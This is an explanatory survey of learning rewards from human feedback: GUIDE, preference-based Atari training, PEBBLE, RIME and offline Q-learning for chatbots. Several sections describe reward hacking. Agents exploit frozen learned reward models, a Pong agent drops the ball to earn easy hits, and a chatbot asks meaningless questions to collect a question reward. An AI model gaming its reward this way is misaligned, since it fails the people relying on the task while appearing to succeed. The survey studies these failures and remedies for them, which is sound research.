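The largest study with live trainers, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), successfully added human feedback to the task's reward. Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithm trained agents by moving a mouse up and down a scale while they watched. The program shifted all feedback back in time by a fixed delay (two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games) before adding it to the reward. The agents used DDPG, which learns Q-values from a replay buffer and trains a separate policy to choose among continuous actions. A second network learned to imitate the trainer and took over giving feedback after ten minutes.

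In the harder games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch an opponent in a maze it could only partly see, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without feedback. In bowling, all the methods scored about the same. GUIDE also beat an updated Deep TAMER by a wide margin in the maze games, but Deep TAMER didn't use the task's reward, so the comparison doesn't show which way of using the feedback is better.

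Several features of the maze games probably protected GUIDE from the problems of shaped rewards. Each step gave a reward of -1, and feedback could not exceed 1, so even with constant praise the agent could not gain reward by repeating a loop. Episodes also lasted at most 15 seconds. The researchers chose the fixed shift by testing themselves, so it was a rough estimate. In the game of catching an opponent, people with faster reflexes trained better agents.

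A designer might want to correct for a trainer's leniency as well as for delay. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, asked 14 people to rate recordings of a robot with either a plain or a cute face. The plain robot got 1.7 times as much praise as criticism and the cute one 2.7 times as much, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.061). They also modified TAMER to turn some praise into punishment at random when a trainer seems too generous. This helped against excessive praise in a few short trials in a grid game. But the program uses the task's own reward to detect excessive praise, so it can't help where people are the only source of reward.

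GUIDE's imitation of the trainer has its own weakness, because it treats a score as meaning the same thing throughout the session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the data from the 50 trainers and found that people often gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different times. They therefore compared scores only within five-second windows, during which a person's standard has little time to change. Each window holds ten scores, which make 45 pairs. Two scores count as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model trained on these pairs then replaced the trainer.

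This method produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games when it used the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, but it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game when it used all 50. Letting the 50 trainers' models vote on each pair solved that problem, and in both maze games the resulting agents beat agents trained on a detailed, expert-designed reward. However, voting needs many trainers for the same task, so it would not suit a robot taught by one person at home.

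## Atari games without the score: rewards learned from human comparisons

GUIDE and DQN-TAMER could fall back on the task's own reward when a trainer's feedback was poor. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a Q-learner without that reward. They blacked out the score in nine Atari games, so the Q-learner had to learn what counts as good play from recordings of an expert and from choices between short video clips.

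Their system builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed that human comparisons covering less than 1% of an agent's experience could teach it Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm that could cope with a learned reward that keeps changing during training. Such changes are harder to handle for a Q-learner with a replay buffer, since it reuses experience from long before the latest change.

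### A reward model trained on pairs of clips

An annotator watches two clips, each 25 agent steps long (about 1.7 seconds), and picks the better one or calls them equal. If the annotator can't compare them, the program discards the pair. The reward model is a small image-processing network that gives each step a number based on the last four screens. The annotator doesn't mark which moments in a clip were good, so the network is trained only to make its numbers add up to a larger total for the preferred clip.

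The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects totals to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that the annotator prefers the first is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Totals of 1 and 0 give 73%, and totals of 3 and 0 give 95%. Training minimises

loss = −(sum over all pairs) [ μ₁ · log P₁ + μ₂ · log P₂ ]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. With totals of 1 and 0, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the annotator picks the first clip and 1.31 if the annotator picks the second.

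People sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The program is therefore designed as if 10% of answers were random, and uses 0.9P + 0.05 in place of P. This limits the loss from any one label to −log 0.05, or about 3, where a single slip on two very different clips could otherwise produce an enormous loss.

The formula depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding the same constant to every step's reward changes nothing. The labels therefore can't say where zero is. In the corridor, an offset like that could persuade the agent never to leave. Here it can't change the best policy, because the program hides lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, which turns each game into one continuing task. (Christiano and colleagues had introduced this rule for another reason: those signals give away information about the task.)

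Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A choice between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between clips worth 10 and 100.

### Starting from demonstrations

The Q-learner is DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It combines double DQN and prioritised replay with a few recordings of human play. Before the agent plays at all, its network trains on the recordings with four losses: a one-step Q-learning loss, a multi-step one, a penalty on large weights, and a large-margin loss that makes the network imitate the expert:

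J = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for all others. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin to 1. If the expert's action has a Q-value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.5. The loss is zero once the Q-value of the expert's action is at least 1 higher than that of any other action.

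The large-margin loss is needed because the recordings show only what the expert did. They contain nothing to correct the values of other actions, so without the loss, any overestimates of those values would spread to earlier states. When Hester and colleagues removed the loss on two games, the agent started much worse and improved more slowly.

Once the agent starts playing, its own transitions fill the rest of the buffer, with new ones overwriting old ones. The recordings stay permanently and get a bonus to their sampling priority. Trained on the true score, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games over the first million steps. It eventually outscored the best recording on 14 games.

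### Replay without stored rewards

In an ordinary DQN, a stored transition includes its reward. Ibarz and colleagues left the reward out. Each time the program draws a minibatch, the current reward model scores it, and the one-step target becomes

y = (reward from the current model) + γ · Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻)

The program retrains the reward model after every 100,000 agent steps, and the buffer holds the agent's last million steps. If the buffer stored rewards, a full buffer would mix rewards from ten versions of the model. Instead, the program computes rewards when it samples transitions, so each retrained model replaces the old rewards immediately. In the corridor example, old rewards took hundreds of thousands of steps to leave the buffer.

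The Q-values don't update along with the rewards, though. Suppose the target network gives the next state a value of 2.0, and retraining lowers the reward for a step from 0.05 to −0.05. The target drops from 2.03 to 1.93. But the 2.0 was learned from many of the old model's rewards, and if the new model gives low rewards throughout that part of the game, the correct value might be close to zero.

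That correction has to spread to earlier states through copies of the target network. The program makes a copy every 8,000 agent steps, so 12 or 13 times before the reward model changes again. With a table and one-step targets, a changed reward could affect values only about 12 steps back in that time, while with γ = 0.99 rewards matter roughly a hundred steps ahead. The program's three-step returns and shared weights speed this up, but the values probably always lag behind the current reward model. In a normal DQN, the targets change only when the weights are copied, but here they also change when the reward model does.

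Priorities can go stale as well. The program sets a transition's priority from its TD error when it adds the transition to the buffer or draws it. If retraining the reward model gives a large reward to a transition that used to have none, the transition keeps its low priority until the program happens to draw it again.

### Why the scale matters

The comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so each time the program retrains the model, it rescales the model's output to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the annotated clips. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by trial and error and describe it as important for stability.

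The large-margin loss may be one reason, because its margin is 1 whatever the scale of the rewards. A reward of 0.05 at every step gives a return of 5, and a reward of 1 gives a return of 100. The margin would hardly influence the Q-values at the larger scale, but it would outweigh the effect of very small rewards.

Resetting the mean also makes the network relearn all of its Q-values, even though the best policy stays the same. If new clips raise the average predicted reward by 0.01, the program subtracts 0.01 from every reward, and every correct Q-value falls by 0.01 × 100 = 1.

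### Nine games and 6,800 labels

Each agent trained for 50 million steps. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest at a falling rate. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Even with the full schedule, the annotator sees at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the total. A person giving 750 labels an hour would finish the full schedule in about nine hours.

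In most runs the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. In a smaller set of experiments, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled the clips, with only one run per condition.

With demonstrations and the full schedule, the agents beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye. The abstract's figure of seven out of nine games matches the paper's count for about 1,000 comparisons. On Private Eye, the comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program also generated extra labels. It did this by pairing clips of the expert with early clips of the agent, from when it had learned only from the demonstrations, and marking the expert's clips as better. Agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress on Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, where random exploration hardly ever finds a reward.

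Without demonstrations, the Q-learner and the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues did well on different games. The Q-learner was ahead on Breakout (100 points to 20) and Enduro (1,600 to 0), and well behind on Beamrider (3,000 to 10,000) and Q\*bert (5,800 to 13,000). They were close on Pong and Seaquest. These figures are rough, and the Q-learner had 6,800 labels while the other agent had 5,500, though the Q-learner did better on Beamrider and Q\*bert with half as many. The policy-gradient agent's zero on Enduro also has little to do with comparisons, since it struggles to pass other cars by chance even when trained on the score. Still, Q-learning worked with a changing reward.

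The next comparison is between training DQfD on the true score and training on rewards learned from the full schedule with the extra automatic labels.

| Game | Expert's average | DQfD, learned reward | DQfD, true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
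| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward did better than the agent trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye, and worse in the other seven games. In Hero it reached a third of the true-score agent's score. The true-score agent had a big advantage because it got a reward at every step.

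The gap on Seaquest arose because the agent never learned to surface its submarine, which the game requires. The program gave only a small penalty at the end of a game, and the extra time for shooting enemies underwater made up for it. In the original DQN, losing a life removed all future value, so the agent lost a great deal by failing to surface.

### Four sources of error

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score:

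- The reward model doesn't fit the labels.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- The annotator makes mistakes.
- The annotator wants something other than a high score.

Only the first two can occur when a program labels clips by the score. To check the fit, the researchers plotted learned rewards against true ones over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The two agreed reasonably well in most games, so the researchers ruled out poor fit. The plots don't justify that conclusion, because they cover only what an agent does after successful training. A reward model can be accurate there and badly wrong in situations that the agent doesn't visit.

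In most games the contractors' labels worked about as well as the program's. They worked better on Beamrider and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the program's labels at similar rates, performance hardly dropped in most games, but it did drop in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips are ties, so the few informative labels matter a lot. Labeling errors therefore explain part of the failure on Montezuma's Revenge, but probably not much of the trouble on Breakout and Pong.

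A mismatch between what the annotators rewarded and what the game rewards explains more. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalize. The agent became passive because doing little reliably avoided death. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit after the restart.

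Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, although favouring exploration might have helped in games where rewards are hard to find. These pits resemble the positive cycles that people created for the simulated dog.

Shaping of this kind can sometimes help. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing cars, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained on the true score.

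### Agents that exploited a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. These agents hacked the learned reward, so their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

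Part of the explanation is timing. The labels constrain only the total for a clip, so the model can place a reward a little too early or too late without any loss. Suppose it spreads the reward for picking up a key over the second before the agent touches it. An agent could then walk towards the key, back away and approach again, collecting the reward each time. (This example is invented, but the paper does blame imprecisely timed rewards for the loopholes.)

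Reward hacking can correct itself while labelling continues. Once the agent spends much of its time near the key, the annotator is shown clips of this behaviour and prefers almost any other clip, so the reward disappears when the reward model is next retrained. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and conclude that a person who keeps giving feedback "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games".

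### Whether continued feedback is enough

Christiano and colleagues had found something similar. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Continued labelling clearly helps, but the claim that it prevents persistent reward hacking is harder to accept, because the human-labelled runs contain an apparent counterexample. An agent that drops the ball to get an easy hit raises its measured reward while failing at the game, and this happened while the contractors were still labelling. More labels from people who prefer clips where the ball is hit wouldn't have fixed this. A 1.7-second clip of a clean hit also doesn't show that the agent gave away a point to get it.

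The learned reward was also corrected slowly, even though labels were collected during training. The schedule implies roughly 50 new labels per 100,000 steps at the start of training and about five at the end, when the annotation buffer already held thousands of older ones. The contractors labelled in batches about every six hours, or 1.2 million agent steps, which is more steps than the whole replay buffer held. A loophole that an agent found late in training could therefore have lasted a while. The paper reports temporary drops in score while the predicted reward went up, especially with noisy labels.

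The frozen-model test also changed two things at once by stopping the labels and starting a new agent. The reward model had learned from clips of the original agent's mistakes at every stage, and the new agent may have made mistakes that those clips didn't show.

Later work on language models supports a weaker version of the claim. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labelling, with a second "gold" reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never went away completely. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the policy to score highly and the reward model to give that same policy low scores. This is meant to remove high scores that the preference data doesn't support, without waiting for an annotator to notice them.

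### Relabelling the whole buffer

Ibarz and colleagues never tested their system with stored rewards, so their results don't show how much recomputing the rewards helped. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tested this in *PEBBLE*, a system for simulated robots. It uses SAC, which also learns Q-values from a replay buffer, and relabels every stored reward each time the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly.

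Relabelling the whole replay buffer needn't take more computation than scoring each minibatch as it is drawn. At the Atari settings, the program draws 25,000 minibatches of 32 transitions between changes to the reward model, which requires at least 800,000 scores. Relabelling a full buffer would require a million. With either method, the Q-values still need more training to reflect the new rewards.

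PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback, by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show more than random twitching. With 1,400 comparisons from a program, it matched SAC trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. When trained on 200 human comparisons instead, it used both legs. Comparisons can therefore remove a loophole in a hand-written reward, at least when the fault is obvious in a one-second clip.

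### Mistaken and inconsistent preferences

Most of these results came from programs that never mislabel a pair. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of less reliable simulated annotators. The probability that one of them prefers the first clip is

exp(β · G₁) / (exp(β · G₁) + exp(β · G₂))

where G is the clip's true total reward, and β sets how consistent the annotator is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. A short-sighted annotator gives less weight to the early part of a clip, another gets 10% of answers wrong, and others skip pairs in which both clips are poor or declare a tie when the totals are close.

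PEBBLE still performed well when the annotator skipped pairs or declared ties, and on the four-legged robot it even did better than with an annotator that always picked a winner. But wrong or inconsistent labels often made its performance much worse. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the training labels less extreme, didn't help.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to find and correct wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label is suspect if the reward model gives it a very low probability. The program computes −ln P for each label, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. It trains on labels for which this value is below a moving threshold. It ignores the others unless the value is above 3 · ln 10, meaning that P is below one in a thousand, in which case it reverses the label.

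With 30% of labels flipped at random, RIME scored 741 on a walking task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. RIME still needs more labels as errors increase. On the four-legged robot, with 2,000 labels, its score fell from 484 at a 10% error rate to 117 at 30%, and doubling the labels raised it only to 301.

People, however, are more likely to make mistakes when two clips look alike or the important detail is hard to see, so real errors aren't spread at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several kinds of error that depend on what the clips contain. At an overall error rate of 10%, these hurt RIME more than random flips did in 83% of cases on three walking and running tasks. Many of the errors fell on pairs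 for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. A wrong label on such a pair doesn't contradict a confident prediction, so the filter has no basis for rejecting it. On the running task, RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons with three methods that don't filter labels.

But mistakes about similar clips can also be nearly harmless. When Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the annotator for CartPole, it got 46% of the pairs wrong, yet the agent still learned fairly well. When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, the agent failed completely. The vision-language model's mistakes were mostly about pictures that looked almost the same, and choosing the wrong one of these distorts the learned reward very little. We therefore can't tell much from the error rate alone about how much damage the errors will do.

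Other recent methods rely less on a single reward model. *TREND* (Li and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models, each of which selects trustworthy labels for the others. It tolerates label error rates of up to 40% but needs some demonstrations. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) learns a summary of the preferred clips and rewards behaviour that resembles it. With noisy labels, its results were more stable than those of earlier methods, and its rewards correlated better with the true ones.

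Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, do not use a separate reward model. Their program first learns from recordings without rewards which situations tend to follow from each action. It then uses the comparisons to fit a few hundred numbers that specify the task. This search has no false minima while the learned features are held fixed, though a second stage adjusts the features too. The method beat earlier ones, often with far fewer labels. The numbers still amount to a reward, since they imply a score for every state and action, but fitting them to a few labels is less likely to cause overfitting than fitting a whole network.

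None of these methods can distinguish a mistake from a difference of opinion. Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of a robot learning backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of their labels. Cheng and colleagues count these disagreements as errors, though some may reflect a different idea of a good backflip.

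## A chatbot trained on people's reactions in chat

In the Atari experiments, people labelled clips while the agent was still training. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, instead trained chatbots by Q-learning from a fixed log of conversations. They computed the rewards afterwards, mostly from users' replies. A chatbot that learns live can learn abusive language from its users, so the researchers wanted to finish training the chatbot and test it before anyone else talked to it.

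### Rewards computed from a log

The log held 14,232 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They came from a website where, over several months, people chatted with more than 40 chatbots, all small neural networks by today's standards. For the Q-learner, the state is the conversation so far, and each action adds one word to the reply from a vocabulary of 20,000. A reply can have at most 30 words. After its last word, the next state also includes the user's response.

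The reward combines seven signals:

| Signal | How the program measures it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 if the bot's reply has a question word, 0.5 if it has a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times the user typed "ha" | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Length of the user's response | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | Emojis that a classifier predicts for the user's text | 0.142 |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the happiest moment came after the unhappiest | 0.142 |
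| Similarity | Closeness in meaning of the user's message and the bot's reply | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.120 |

Most of these are implicit feedback, since the users were just chatting. The bot can earn the question reward whatever the user does.

The Q-network and target network both started as copies of a language model already trained to predict the next word in film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Without this pretraining, the Q-learner would have had to learn English from 14,232 exchanges.

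### Why a fixed log worsens overestimation

The log contains at most 14,232 × 30 ≈ 427,000 choices of a word. Long conversations hardly ever repeat, so for most states the log records what happened after only one word, and the network has to estimate the values of the other 19,999. Q-learning then uses the largest estimate in its target. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 20,000 would be an overestimate of about 4.0 on average, compared with 1.03 for the four actions in Breakout.

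An agent that is still playing corrects an overestimate by trying the overvalued action, getting a lower reward than expected and lowering its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed log can't do this. Suppose a logged reply continues "how are" with "you", but the network gives "you" a value of 0.5 and "spoon" a value of 1.4. The target for "are" uses the higher value, 1.4. The log doesn't contain "how are spoon", so no transition corrects that value, and bootstrapping carries the error back to "how" and then to earlier words.

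Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, which limits how much bias builds up. If every step adds a bias of 4.0, the total settles at 4.0 when γ = 0.5 and at 396 when γ = 0.99. But if the discount applies to every word, as the paper's formulas imply, a reward ten words later counts for only 0.1% of its value.

Expert examples don't solve the problem. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), ran plain Q-learning on a log of CartPole games played by a fully trained agent. The new agent failed to learn because an expert's games cover too few of the possible states and moves.

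### The lowest of five estimates

The first remedy makes the target pessimistic about words whose values are uncertain. The program runs the target network five times, each time using dropout to switch off a different random selection of units, and keeps the lowest of the five values for each word. Suppose "you" gets 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.48, while "spoon" gets 1.4, 0.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.1. The minimums are 0.48 and −0.3, so the target now uses "you".

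A common alternative is to train two networks and use the lower of their two value estimates. That needs more memory, and here both networks would start from the same pretrained weights, so they might well make the same errors.

Among 20,000 words, some will get a high value in all five runs by luck. Even if the errors in the five runs were independent, the largest of the 20,000 minimums would be about 1.2 standard deviations too high. But the runs share most of their weights, so the remaining bias is probably larger.

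### A penalty for departing from the pretrained model

The second remedy, KL control, uses the pretrained language model as a guide to which words are plausible. In place of the reward r, the learner maximises

r / c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

Here p is the probability the pretrained model gives the word, π is the probability the new policy gives it, and c, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much the reward counts. The last two terms are a penalty. Its average over the words the policy chooses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

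Suppose the new policy chooses a word with probability 0.4. If the pretrained model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69. If the pretrained model gives it one in 100,000, the penalty is 10.6. A perfect score on the question reward adds only 0.157 / 2 ≈ 0.08, so asking questions can't offset the penalty for nonsense. The −log π term also rewards variety, which matters because chatbots tend to end up repeating a few stock replies.

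### The soft maximum

The third remedy replaces the maximum in the target. The learner estimates a quantity called Ψ (psi):

Ψ(s, a) = r / c + log p(a|s) + γ · log [ sum over a′ of exp Ψ(s′, a′) ]

It then chooses each word with a probability proportional to exp Ψ. Jaques and colleagues argue that this reduces overestimation because it avoids a hard maximum over noisy estimates. That can't be the whole explanation, since the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is never smaller than the largest exponent.

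The log p term inside Ψ makes the difference. If we write Ψ(s′, a′) as log p(a′|s′) + v(a′), where v is the rest of the value, the soft maximum becomes

log [ sum over a′ of p(a′|s′) · exp v(a′) ]

so each word counts in proportion to its pretrained probability. Suppose "spoon" has a probability of one in 100,000 and v = 1.4, and every other word has v = 0.5. The hard maximum of v is 1.4, but the soft maximum is 0.50. An overvalued word that is also plausible gets much less correction.

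### What the raters thought

Ninety people recruited online gave 718 ratings, each after at least three exchanges with a bot. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The follow-up used a larger log of 45,179 exchanges, a somewhat different reward and a simpler pretrained model. Its 600 ratings came from 80 people.

| Version | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
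|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| With the dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Highest Q-value among words sampled from the pretrained model | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| KL control | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL control with the soft maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Pretrained model without Q-learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |

The 11.91 is probably a mistake, because the five scores that make up the total add up to 10.92. Either way, the versions with KL control did significantly better than the other Q-learners in both studies. The evidence for the other two remedies is weak. Adding the soft maximum to KL control raised the total slightly in 2019 and lowered it slightly in 2020, and the dropout minimum made little difference by itself. All of these changes are within the margin of error.

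Plain Q-learning failed. The bot asked a question every turn and always used all 30 words, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The questions are reward hacking, because a question word and a question mark earn the full question reward even if the question makes no sense. The bot gets no reward for long replies, so their length may come from errors in the Q-values. Ending the reply is one of the possible actions, and the bot takes it only when no other word has a higher Q-value.

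With KL control, the same reward was fairly harmless. A penalised bot trained only to ask questions had a total score of 14.71 and the highest fluency score of any Q-learner in the 2019 study. Penalised bots trained on users' reactions became cheerful and supportive, and said they were glad to see the user.

### Better reactions and worse ratings

The last row of the table is a serious problem for the method, because the pretrained model got better ratings than any version trained on people's reactions. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, the new bots beat the pretrained model on elicited reactions, such as sentiment and laughter, but not on rated quality. The 2020 follow-up gives the scores. Reactions to the bot with KL control and the soft maximum were 0.25 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.04 below it for the pretrained model. But the bot's rating was nearly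 five points lower than the pretrained model's, and users gave it fewer upvotes relative to downvotes.

Part of the reason is that the bot was repetitive. The ratings differed most on diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and this bot scored 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the bots had narrowed their replies to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in a small log. They also acknowledge that their reward signals probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

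The way the researchers combined the signals may have made the bot worse. The follow-up also trained eight bots on a single signal each, and all eight scored higher than the comparable bot trained on the combined reward, which scored 11.30, though some only slightly. The best scored 15.48 and was rewarded only for avoiding repetition. The researchers had tried only three sets of weights for combining the signals.

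### Reactions compared with votes

The website let people vote on each reply, and the instructions encouraged them to do so. Jaques and colleagues conclude that votes were still too rare to learn from and that implicit signals are a more scalable source of reward. In the 2019 study, a bot trained on votes alone scored 13.00, and one trained on the user's sentiment scored 15.40.

The follow-up doesn't show the same advantage. Its bot trained on votes scored 14.53, compared with 14.40 for the bot trained on sentiment and 14.28 for the one trained on laughter, with margins of error of about two points. The follow-up's log was three times as large, so it may have contained enough votes to be useful.

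Votes also helped the researchers choose the implicit signals. They computed 30 candidates and kept those that agreed with the votes. Conversation length, which was part of the 2019 reward, failed this test because upvoted replies didn't score higher on it. A person may keep typing because the conversation is enjoyable or because the bot hasn't understood. A few explicit votes can therefore help in choosing implicit signals, even when there aren't enough votes to train on.

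### Conservative Q-learning

KL control needs a good model of which actions are plausible. Language has one, but many other tasks don't. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect from the log alone, by adding a term to the loss:

α · [ log (sum over a of exp Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_log) ] + ½ · (TD error)²

Here a_log is the action in the log, and α sets the strength of the correction. The first part pushes down all Q-values, the largest ones most, and the second pushes the logged action's value back up. Suppose three words have values of 0.5, 1.4 and 0.3, and the log contains the first. The words receive 23%, 57% and 19% of the downward push, and the first word receives all of the upward push, so the second word's value falls fastest because it is high and has no support in the log.

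Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, though limited data leaves a small chance that this fails. On many benchmark tasks, their method achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. It was also the only method that beat simple imitation on several logs of human behaviour.

An agent can be too pessimistic, though. If it undervalues everything outside the log, it can't improve much on the behavior in the log. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this excess pessimism by using multi-step returns from the log. Their method consistently beat one-step methods on a standard set of offline tasks.

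### Learning only from words in the log

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) avoids bad guesses more directly, by never using them. It replaces the maximum over all words with an estimate, V, of how good the better *logged* words are. It fits V to the Q-values of the logged words with an asymmetric squared error, weighted τ when the Q-value is above V and 1 − τ when it is below.

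For example, suppose that words logged in similar states have values of 0 and 1 equally often. With τ = 0.5, V is the average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9, V settles where

0.9 · (1 − V) = 0.1 · V

which gives V = 0.9, close to the best logged value. To write a reply, the program takes a language model that imitates the log and multiplies each word's probability by exp(β · (Q − V)), where β controls the strength of the steering. The method, ILQL, also includes a small conservative term.

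Snell and colleagues tested ILQL against an adaptation of the Ψ method on a game in which a bot asks questions to identify a picture. The bot loses a point for each turn it needs and two more whenever the other player answers yes or no. ILQL averaged −5.57, conservative Q-learning −7.32 and Ψ −10.05. Imitating the logged conversations scored −10.85, only slightly worse than Ψ. The other player was a program, and Snell and colleagues were testing their own method, but ILQL's lead over Ψ is large.

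They also trained bots on four million Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment with a positive number of upvotes and 0 for one with a negative number. A model that predicts upvotes gave the resulting comments 9.83 out of 10, compared with 4.87 for imitation, so explicit votes can work well as a reward when there are millions of them. But the 9.83 is weak evidence that people would have liked the comments. A separate filter gave them an average toxicity score of −5.00 with no measurable variation, which implies that it rated every one moderately toxic.

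### Keeping what a language model already knows

By 2024, Q-learning still scaled poorly to large language models, and imitation did as well or better on many dialogue tasks. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) attributes this to two problems. First, the training targets keep changing, which seems to cause more trouble in large networks. Second, a language model produces probabilities but Q-learning needs values, so developers usually add a new output layer with random weights and lose much of what the model has learned about predicting the next word.

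One solution is to store the Q-values in the language model's word probabilities. Training raises the probability of each logged word in proportion to its Q-learning target and spreads the remainder over the other words. If 60% of the replies in the log continue with "you", and that choice has a value of 0.5, the learned probability is about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the value. This method requires total rewards between 0 and 1. But its loss is almost the same as in ordinary language-model training, and it doesn't require a new layer.

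In Twenty Questions, where each wrong question costs a point, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and imitation −17.3. On Wordle, Q-SFT and ILQL were about equal. When the researchers used only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew with the size of the language model, as would be expected if Q-SFT preserves more of the model's knowledge. Even the largest of these models had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The opponent was another language model.

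### From KL control to current language models

The penalty for departing from a pretrained model has become a standard part of training language models on human preferences, usually without Q-learning. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, put the two back together. They write the Q-value of a word as

Q(s, a) = τ · log [ π(a|s) / p(a|s) ] + V(s)

where p is the model before this stage of training, V(s) is the value of the text so far, and τ is the strength of the penalty. At the start π equals p, so every word has the same Q-value and the model writes exactly as before. Any change to the Q-values during training also changes the policy.

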